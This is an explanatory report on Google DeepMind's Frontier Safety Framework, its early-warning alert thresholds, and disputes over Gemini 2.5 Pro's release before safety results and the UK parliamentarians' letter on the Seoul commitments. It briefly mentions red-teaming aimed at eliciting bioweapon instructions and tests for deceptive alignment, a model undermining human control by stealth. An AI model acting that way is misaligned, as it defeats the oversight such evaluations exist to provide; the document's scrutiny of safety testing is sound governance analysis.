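# Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Safety Reporting and Its Early-Warning Alert Thresholds

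## How Google tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and what it has promised

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks in many fields. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops them and tests its most capable models for skills that could help someone do very serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. Google first published its rules for this testing, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It has also joined other developers in public promises about testing and reporting.

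In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing any results of its dangerous-capability tests. That August, sixty UK parliamentarians accused the company of breaking promises it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Several Gemini models have also triggered an early-warning alert in Google's own safety framework, and readers disagree about what Google must then do.

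### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model has a skill that someone could use to cause serious harm. Testers might, for example, ask a model to break into a computer network in a closed environment and record how far it gets. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the general case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*; ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. They point out that training tends to produce some skills that nobody planned or foresaw, so developers have to test the model itself to find its dangers. They were concerned with very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

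Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Google's framework deals mostly with the first. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the skills to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions.

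Developers need to test how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, not just whether it has reached it, because training continues between tests. A developer who checks only whether the model has reached that level may find out when the model is already dangerous and the safeguards are not ready. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised developers to look for early signs in weaker models before training a stronger one. They also advised against promising customers or investors a firm release date, since a worrying result might force a delay.

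Measuring how close a model is to a dangerous capability is harder than measuring whether it has one, because the tester has to learn something from the model's failures. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, point to work by Google's safety team on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. The same team asked expert forecasters to predict future capabilities.

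### From danger level to alert

Google has issued four versions of the framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. The wording has changed considerably, but the basic structure remains.

Google's testing begins with the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as a level of capability at which a model may pose heightened risk without added safeguards. Later versions specify a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google traces the main paths by which a model could cause such harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need.

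Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, includes a CCL called "Cyber uplift level 1". Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person to do something harmful, compared with a stated baseline. A model reaches this CCL if, compared with the AI technology of 2024, it can cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Other CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 of the framework (2026) added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks that are significant but not severe.

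Early warning evaluations are the tests that measure how close a model is to a CCL. Google tries to equip the model for them as later users might, for instance with scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The alert threshold is the result on these evaluations that signals that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. Google deliberately sets it below the CCL, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. (In version 1.0 Google spoke of a model "passing" its early warning evaluations, an odd word for bad news. The term "alert threshold" arrived with version 2.0.)

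### How wide the buffer has to be

In Version 1.0, Google DeepMind attached numbers to the buffer. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts or improves an existing model.

Effective compute combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into a single number. Google calculates it using scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how performance improves as models grow. Raw compute is only the amount of calculation used in training, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in performance because one had better data or a better training method. If a new method gets the same performance from half the calculation, a model trained with it using the original amount has about twice the effective compute. Google roughly estimates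 that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Suppose a CCL lies at 600 units of effective compute. In version 1.0, Google wanted evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six of the CCL. The alert must therefore go off by 100 units (600 ÷ 6). In this example, it goes off at exactly 100.

If Google tests a model at 90 units, there is no alert, and the next test is due at six times that, or 540 units, which is still below the CCL of 600. So the model cannot pass the CCL between two tests, provided Google keeps to its schedule. This protection requires a buffer at least as wide as the interval between tests. If Google had set the alert at 300 units, half the CCL, a model tested at 120 would have raised no alert, and by its next test, at 720, it would already have passed the CCL.

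Two models at very different levels can set off the same alert at 100 units. One is at 120 and would need a fivefold increase to reach the CCL. The other was at 90 in the previous round and is now at 540, so it would need an increase of only about 11 per cent. Google can conclude from the alert alone that a model may reach the CCL before the next round and therefore needs a closer look now. It cannot tell how much room is left, or whether the model has already reached the CCL. A developer that skipped a test, for example, might get its first alert from a model at 700, which is past the CCL.

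The three-month rule applies the same reasoning to time. A company may keep improving a model by fine-tuning while its measured effective compute hardly changes, so a schedule based only on compute could leave a long gap between tests.

Unlike in the example, no one can look up where Google's actual CCLs lie on a scale of effective compute, because they are descriptions in words, such as the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The width of a real buffer therefore depends on a forecast of how capabilities will grow, and the unpredictability of that growth was a large part of the argument for testing. The testing schedule was also an aim rather than a firm commitment. By version 2.0, Google DeepMind had dropped the figures and wrote only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

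### From alert to safety case

After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, bringing in internal and external experts as needed. It then draws up a response plan, which may include mitigations, more testing, or both. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also allowed for the plan to put release or further development on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough.

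The framework has two kinds of safeguards, which it calls mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model privately and remove its built-in protections. For each CCL, Google recommends a security level from a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Deployment mitigations limit misuse once the model is available to users. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering and monitoring its use, and closing accounts.

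If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google must prepare a safety case, which is a written, assessable argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. Under Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company develops the safeguards and the safety case together, and a corporate governance body must review and approve the case before general availability. General availability means public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a limited or experimental release may not count.

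Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists factors besides the strength of the safeguards that may count in a safety case. One is whether a rival's public model is at the same CCL with weaker protections, in which case Google's own release would add less risk.

Reaching an alert threshold has different consequences from reaching a CCL. Under version 3.0, if Google judges a model to be below every CCL, it considers the model's severe risk acceptable and may release it without a safety case, even if the model has set off an alert. Google DeepMind says in the same version that it also applies safeguards throughout a model's life, for many kinds of risk, and in some cases before a model reaches a CCL.

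Google itself sets the thresholds, judges how close a model has come to them and decides whether a safety case is good enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the 2026 version of the framework an improvement overall but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Published test results are therefore especially important, because outsiders have little other evidence.

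### Three sets of public promises

Google's framework is a company document that Google can revise. Critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release could also point to three sets of voluntary commitments that came out of dealings between governments and AI developers.

Google's earliest promises date from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from Google and six other companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). These include testing models for dangerous capabilities and publishing reports on significant new models. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

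The G7 group of large economies followed with a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" on managing risks and reporting on new systems. It lists no signatories, so anyone who wants to hold a company to it must first show that the company endorsed it.

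At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Google and fifteen other organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight undertakings on assessing, limiting and disclosing severe risks. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Google had published version 1.0 of its framework a few days before the Seoul summit.

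"Voluntary" describes how Google came to make these promises. Whether it kept them is a separate matter.

### Two kinds of breach

A developer commits a procedural breach of these promises when it fails to carry out a promised step, such as publishing a report on time, and a substantive breach when it releases a model without the safeguards it promised for that model's level of risk.

A developer can commit a procedural breach without a substantive one, or the reverse. If it tests a model thoroughly, finds nothing alarming and releases it, but publishes the model card (a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) two months late, the breach is procedural. The delay doesn't make the model more dangerous. The breach is substantive if a developer publishes a complete report on the day of release showing that the model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), but has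 added no safeguards.

Until a developer publishes its overdue report, outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer whose tests went badly. The delay therefore removes their main way of checking for the more serious breach, missing safeguards. But a missing report is not evidence that safeguards are missing too, so a critic who alleges both needs evidence for each.

Whether Google reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro too late is a procedural question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as a release and when a report is due. None of the three sets of promises gives a deadline in days for reporting on a new model.

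The other question is what Google has committed to do when a model triggers an alert. If it must apply safeguards, releasing the model without them is a substantive breach. If it only needs a response plan, which might consist only of further tests, then as long as the model stays below the CCL, Google can break its commitment only by failing to draw up the plan or carry it out.

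## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety findings

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". It was the first model of the Gemini 2.5 family, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a news report on the launch. Anyone could use it for free, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI, a campaign group, published the timeline to draw people to a protest, but its account of the main events matches the press reports.

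Google published a lot about the model's performance but nothing about safety tests, and its announcement did not contain the word "safety", as the newsletter Transformer pointed out that week in *Google breaks its promises*.

### Three weeks without a model card

Transformer accused Google of breaking a promise to the US government, but it was more worried that, without a model card, nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had run any safety evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, so it might carry the same risk. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment when the article went to press.

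On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a model card, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The spokesperson did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

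In a different explanation, which PauseAI quotes, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

Both answers could be true, but they imply different things about when a report was due. Calling the report "forthcoming" suggests that it was not ready yet, while calling the model "experimental" suggests that Google's policy did not require a card at that stage, even if one was ready.

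### The April card and its critics

Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, which it was by then calling a "preview". The card covers the model's design, training hardware, benchmark scores and known limitations. It also gives five scores from automated tests, which compare the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on measures such as how often it breaks Google's rules on harmful content. It contains no results on weapons, cyberattacks or any other dangerous capability.

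Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he objected that it left out the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous output such as instructions for a bioweapon. He inferred that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release and perhaps still had not. He also said Google might have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had access to the model.

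A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson said Google would publish a fuller technical report when it released the final version, and a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston also worried that one report per family might not cover fine-tuned versions. Developers often fine-tune a model for a special purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave very differently from the original.

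*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) cites two more critics. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that the report's sparse information, published weeks after the launch, made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. If he was right, Google had released the whole Gemini 2.0 generation without publishing such results.

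Other developers also published little or no safety information for some models. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as short as Google's, according to Kahn and Nolan, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. OpenAI did publish one for o3 and o4-mini, which it released the day Google's card came out. Bankston accused the industry as well as Google of a "race to the bottom".

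### How the card changed

Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. It replaced the short card with a 17-page document that gave details of specific evaluations, as TIME later reported. Google revised the card again on 9 May, and more than half of that version, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), covers tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google reported that the model had reached no CCL but had reached the alert threshold for Cyber uplift level 1, which serves as an early warning.

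In the introduction to the April card, Google promised further reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that sentence, and the card contained the promised findings. The most likely reason for the removal is that Google had decided to publish the findings in the card itself, since no stand-alone report on Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have appeared in between.

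But the deleted sentence had also promised regular reports, and Google did not replace that promise. In the May card, it said it would keep performing frontier safety evaluations regularly, but did not commit to publishing the results. It later returned to publishing separate reports, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page now offers safety reports with full results, including one for Gemini 3 Pro.

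Gülen reports that Wildeford and Woodside said the April card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A surviving copy dated 16 April does mention it, in a single bullet point in a list of evaluation types, with no results. The two critics may have overlooked the line, or Google may have added it after they read the card without changing the date. This makes little difference to their complaint, because the bullet point tells readers only that a kind of test existed, not how the model performed.

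Google first mentioned outside testers in the 28 April version of the model card, without naming them. In the May card, Google said that it had not run an open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks itself and that its external testers covered chemistry. But it reported only its internal results for CBRN threats, so for chemistry, readers had scores on multiple-choice questions and no expert judgement of what the model could help someone do. Google later gave TIME some of the testers' names in response to questions about the parliamentarians' letter.

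Google also restated some of its April figures for the same model. The model's rate of rule-breaking on text prompts was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's in the April card and 7.0 points lower in May. For prompts with images, the improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the gain in following instructions while remaining safe fell from 12.6 to 4.3. Google attributed the differences to better evaluations, including changes to the automated grader and the set of test questions. All the scores still favoured the newer model, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on the test.

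The May card also covered a new version of the model, labelled "05-06" for 6 May, so it partly answers Bankston's question about modified models. Google reran some of its cybersecurity tests on the new version. It ran no new tests in the other three areas: CBRN, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (a model's ability to undermine human control by stealth). It reasoned that the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas, so the new version was unlikely to have reached a CCL. Google published all this within three days of 6 May, so it can evidently report quickly when it has recent results to build on.

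Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available in June and published the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the same month. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) referred readers to the report on 27 June, about three months after the public first gained access to the model. The report covers the whole Gemini 2.5 family, as Google had announced in April. According to PauseAI, none of Google's reports from April to June named the outside testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

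### Had Google finished its tests?

Bankston's suspicion that Google released the model before testing it properly is more serious than the complaint that the report was late. The public documents do not establish whether his suspicion is correct.

In its 2 April statement to Fortune, Google mentioned internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Staff outside the team that built the model run the assurance evaluations, which Google uses to decide on releases. According to the model cards, both kinds mainly test whether the model follows Google's content rules. Google could therefore have completed every test it mentioned while its dangerous-capability tests were still under way.

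The April card is better evidence in Google's favour. In it, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations and red-teaming exercises "prior to release", and the list that follows includes the bullet on the Frontier Safety Framework. However, the card was for the "preview", so "release" could mean the one in April. By 9 May, Google had removed the words "prior to release". The edit may be innocent, since Google was by then describing two versions with different release dates. Google did not say in either card when it ran the tests.

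Google also wrote in the May card that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. By this reasoning, which relies on the safety buffer, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and tested the new model afterwards. Google did not say that it had done so.

By Google's account, the forecast was correct, because the new model reached an alert threshold but no CCL. In March, though, outsiders had little way to check the forecast. If Woodside was right about the publication record, Google had not released the Gemini 2.0 results either, so the public could not examine the tests of the new model or the Gemini 2.0 tests that were supposed to make its release safe.

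Bankston's alternative explanation was that Google had a policy of withholding results until every user had access. This does not fit well with later events, because Google published its results at the end of April, well before general availability.

### What the White House and G7 promises require

Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework did not require Google to publish test results, so the complaint about reporting rests on the promises Google made outside the framework.

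The White House commitments of July 2023 have the most detailed wording. Google promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", as quoted by Transformer. To be in scope, a model must be "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

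Gemini 2.5 Pro was new and public, and Google promoted it as its most capable model yet. It was also "overall" more powerful than its rivals on any ordinary reading of the word. In the April card, it led on single attempts in science and mathematics, and on visual reasoning and long documents, though rival models beat it on one test each of code generation, autonomous coding and factual recall. The case is easier to make if "current" refers to the models of July 2023, when the companies made the promise.

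(The definition has an odd consequence. By 9 May Google's own table included OpenAI's o3, which outscored the March version of Gemini on five of the seven benchmarks with a figure for both. A company that judged scope on the day of the report could argue that its duty had lapsed while it was writing. Google did not argue this, and the clause is about releases, so the release date is the sensible one to use.)

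The commitments also list what a report should include. Nolan and Kahn quote the list in full, and Google's cards can be set against it:

| Content promised to the White House | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities | Automated safety scores; no dangerous-capability results | Both kinds of result |
| Significant limitations in performance | Short paragraph | Short paragraph |
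| Effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias | No discussion | No discussion beyond a list of prohibited content, such as hate speech |
| Results of adversarial testing | Mentions red-teaming; no results | Describes red-teaming; a summary of CBRN tests that included adversarial questions |

Companies may leave out dangerous-capability findings that would be irresponsible to disclose. That exception could justify withholding the details of a virology test, for example, but it is hard to justify omitting the whole subject, especially since Google published a detailed account twelve days later.

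When Google called the accusation "inaccurate" on 17 April, it had not yet delivered the report it had promised. Its best defence was that the report was not yet late, since the White House clause sets no deadline. Read literally, the clause allows a company to publish its report a month or even a year after the release.

This literal reading has some merit, because a company that had to publish on release day might rush its evaluations to meet a marketing schedule, and a careful report in May could be more useful than a thin one in March. But the companies also agreed to report the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate "the model's fitness for deployment", and people who want to judge that fitness need the results at about the time of deployment. If Google wanted an extra month, it could have said so when it made the promise. Critics cannot prove a missed deadline from the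 wording alone, but they have a good case that Google defeated much of the report's purpose by waiting.

In a separate clause of the White House document, the companies committed to developing internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, drawing on independent experts. Google later mentioned external testers but did not say when they did their work, so the cards do not show whether any of them had access to the model before the public did.

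The G7 code is a weaker basis for the complaint. Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among the companies that committed to comply with it after the Hiroshima meeting in October 2023, while Bankston dated such pledges to 2024. The passage they quote covers public reporting of the capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of advanced AI systems. It has no threshold like the White House's industry frontier, so it could apply to more models, but the required content is much more general. It does not mention dangerous-capability results or set a date.

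Google's April card mostly satisfied the G7 wording. It included benchmark scores, a paragraph on limitations and a list of suitable uses, but little on unsuitable ones. The G7 wording supports criticism of the 22 days that passed before any card appeared, but it gives much weaker grounds for criticizing the lack of dangerous-capability results.

### An experiment open to everyone

The reporting clause that Transformer quotes does not contain the word "experimental". Google's explanation to TechCrunch therefore works as a defence only if an experimental release does not count as a "public release".

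Some experimental releases restrict who can use the model. A company might give a new model to a few hundred chosen testers under contract, watch what they do with it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental was free and open to anyone. In mid-April, Kahn and Nolan still described limits on what users could do with the preview, which was available through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, but they also reported that Google was making the model widely available to American college students. Limits on use can reduce how much someone gets out of a model in a day, but they do not keep it away from people who might misuse it. The risk that a dangerous-capability test measures depends on access, whatever the product is called.

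Google's model cards further weaken the distinction between experimental and preview releases. The April card is for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but its benchmark scores come from the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the May card, Google renamed the "Preview" model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The model that received a card in April was therefore the same one that Google had considered too experimental for a card in March.

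In Google's defense, an experimental model keeps changing, so a report on it can quickly go out of date. Google released another version within six weeks and revised several published figures in that time. Writing a full technical report for every trial version would take a lot of work for little benefit. Gülen notes that Google, unlike its rivals, published such reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. But in March the critics could have managed with a single page stating which dangerous capabilities Google had tested for, when it had tested for them, and whether the model had come near a CCL.

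The defence is more consistent with Google's own framework than with the White House promise, which does not distinguish between early releases and general availability. The framework ties the approval of safety cases to general availability, so Google was used to treating earlier releases as a separate stage.

Google was more cautious in May with Deep Think, a mode it was developing in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. In a blog post, *Gemini 2.5*, the company announced that it was taking "extra time" for frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts before it released the mode widely. In March, it had released the model to the public five weeks before it published the evaluation results.

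The parliamentarians who wrote to Google that August wanted to remove the ambiguity created by the two uses of "release". They asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to commit to a set timeline for its safety reports, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

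## The letter from sixty UK parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, in an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Sir Demis Hassabis, sixty UK parliamentarians accused the company of failing to keep the promises Google had made in Seoul. PauseAI UK organised the letter and shared it exclusively with TIME before publishing it.

The signatories alleged procedural breaches. They complained that Google reported late and said nothing about outside testing, but they did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked necessary safeguards.

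### Signatures and demands

PauseAI's volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign, according to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The list has since grown to 63 names from more than ten political parties. Only 14 of the signatories are MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. Another 22 are peers or bishops, and 27 belong to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The letter is therefore evidence of concern across parties but not of a majority view in Parliament.

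The signatories include Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary. Kidron said people needed to know who had tested a model and when. Browne warned that if leading companies treated their commitments as optional, they might race to release ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

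They asked Google to do three things:

1. Define deployment as the point when the public can use a model.
2. Publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent organisations tested the model, and when.

PauseAI had already made these demands, in the same words, for a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI says in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) that its ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development, but the parliamentarians asked for much less. Their letter refers to estimates that advanced AI has a 10 per cent or greater chance of causing human extinction, but someone who rejects those estimates could still support all three demands.

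Other companies had also reported late or not at all. TIME noted that Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that his group was worried about other companies too and had chosen Google because it was close by. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but the laboratory still has its headquarters in London.

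### The Seoul promises in detail

The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, though TIME and Fortune both dated it to February. AGORA dates the commitments to 21 May 2024. Three of the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs are relevant to the letter.

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, "including before deploying" them. These assessments should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". External evaluators could include independent third parties, a company's home government and other bodies that this government considers suitable.

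In paragraph VII, the companies promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. A company may withhold information if the added risk or the disclosure of sensitive commercial information would outweigh the benefit to society. It should still share the details with trusted actors, such as its home government, "as appropriate".

In paragraph VIII, each company promises to explain "how, if at all," outside actors such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. The parliamentarians addressed only outside involvement in risk assessment.

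The companies define a home government as that of the country where an organisation is headquartered. Google was the signatory, so the home government is that of the United States, even though DeepMind is in London. The companies define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a definition that easily covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they don't define "deploying" or set a date for publishing anything about a particular model.

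TIME and Fortune both wrote that the companies had promised to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments. The phrase comes from a list of good practices above the numbered paragraphs, where it covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Any duty to tell the public about risk assessments comes from paragraph VII, which allows exceptions.

### The spirit of one paragraph and the letter of another

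PauseAI's more detailed background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. On paragraph I, it complains that Google published its first safety report almost a month after release and did not mention external testing in it. On paragraph VIII, it complains that Google did not say whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked.

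PauseAI doesn't say why it separates the two commitments, but their wording suggests a reason. Paragraph I is a promise to assess risks, which a company does largely out of public view. Google said it had tested the model before release, and PauseAI had no proof that it hadn't. The words "as appropriate" also let Google argue that it did not need outside evaluators. Paragraph VIII is a promise to explain something, and anyone can check whether a company has done so.

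PauseAI makes two complaints under paragraph I, but neither fits well because that paragraph does not require a company to publish anything. The complaint about the late report belongs under paragraph VII, which the background paper does not quote, and the complaint about missing information on external testers belongs under paragraph VIII. It remains unclear whether Google properly assessed the model before 25 March, and the late report cannot settle that.

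### Google's silence about governments

PauseAI's case is strongest on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how outside actors take part, at least for the spring of 2025. Nolan and Kahn asked Google about the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, and its American counterpart. When Google left the question unanswered in April, they concluded that it was "potentially in violation" of the promise.

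The words "if at all" do little to excuse Google, because they allow a company to involve no outsiders but still require it to say so. Google could have met this part of the promise by telling the reporters that no government had tested the model.

A better defence is that paragraph VIII concerns how a company assesses its "models and systems" in general and does not mention a statement for each model. On that reading, Google could comply by describing its usual practice, and its Frontier Safety Framework provides for consulting external experts as needed. However, readers could not tell from that provision whether those experts included governments. Google's usual practice had once included sharing earlier generations of Gemini with UK AISI, so reporters had good reason to ask whether it still did.

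Google can also point out that paragraph VIII has no deadline. By August it had named several outside testers, though only after five months and in reply to a magazine's questions. Neither TIME nor Fortune reported an answer about the American institute. That institute is part of the US government, the only government to which the commitments give a special role in Google's case.

### The late report

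The parliamentarians told Hassabis that a "minimal" model card had appeared a month after the release, but the gap was 22 days. Google had since published fuller documents, which they did not mention, so their complaint about the test results was by then mostly about timing.

Paragraph VII, like the White House promise, sets no deadline, so Google can again defend itself on the literal wording, and critics can give the same reply. The letter's second demand, for a specific timeline, would hardly be necessary if Google had already agreed to one in Seoul. But neither exception in paragraph VII obviously excused the delay, since Google later published the results.

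The signatories had a stronger case when they rejected the "experimental" label. Google had told TechCrunch that such releases were limited, but TIME found that days earlier Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". A release this wide seems to count as "deploying" in any useful sense of the word.

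### When UK AISI received the model

Google gave TIME a more informative answer than it had in April. A spokesperson said the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with external experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said UK AISI had received the model only after its 25 March release.

In a statement to TIME and Fortune, Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", as part of its development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune's report on the letter did not include the date of UK AISI's access, so a reader could easily have concluded that the institute had checked the model before its public release.

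Both of Google's statements can be true. Google said that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, but did not say that the testing took place before the release. Google continued development after March, issuing an updated version in May and making the model generally available in June. If UK AISI tested the model in April, for example, Google could describe the work as part of its development process, and even as testing before general availability, although people had been using the model since March.

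So the statements conflict only if development ends when the public gets access. The parliamentarians wanted to remove this ambiguity with their first demand. In their third, they asked for testing dates as well as the testers' names, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the date turned out to matter more than who did the testing.

Testing after release still has some value. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so if UK AISI had found a dangerous ability in April, Google could have added filters, restricted access or withdrawn the model. It could not have done this if it had published the weights. But a finding in April would have come too late to prevent any harm users had already done, and Google would have had to restrict or withdraw a popular product instead of delaying its launch.

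### Did the parliamentarians understate the breach?

The signatories wrote their letter without the information Google gave to TIME. They objected that Google would not say whether UK AISI had taken part in testing. UK AISI's lack of access before the release supports a more serious accusation, that Google left out a test it should have run.

The argument rests on paragraph I, in which Google promised to assess risks before deployment and agreed that its assessments should consider outside evaluations as appropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably the most capable model available in March 2025, so outside evaluation before release was appropriate then if it ever was. UK AISI is also one of the few government bodies set up to do such work, largely to find dangers before the public is exposed to them.

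Google gave a date only for UK AISI and has not said when Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis began their work. Some critics also infer that if even UK AISI had to wait, no other outside tester is likely to have had the model before release. That is possible but far from certain, because Google might have arranged early access for a private company under contract more easily than for a foreign government's institute.

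Google's best reply is that the companies wrote only that assessments "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", without saying who decides what is appropriate. UK AISI is not part of Google's home government, so it has no special claim to a model under paragraph I. Google could have used a different outside evaluator, or judged its internal tests sufficient for an early version. Paragraph I also covers a model's whole life, so Google can say that an evaluation in April or May counted towards the same continuing assessment.

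Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before deployment. By late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the institute that access. A month later in Seoul, the companies signed a text that gives government testing before release as one example of what they should consider, as appropriate. This wording is weaker than the Bletchley promise, and a critic who cites only the Seoul commitments has to rely on it.

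Even so, "as appropriate" can't mean "whenever the company likes", because then the sentence would commit Google to nothing. Google evidently thought it appropriate for UK AISI to test this model, since it handed the model over in time for the institute to test it by August. It would need a reason why the same test was inappropriate a few weeks or months earlier. The public wouldn't expect a safety commitment to give way to a wish to launch quickly, and Google has not offered another reason.

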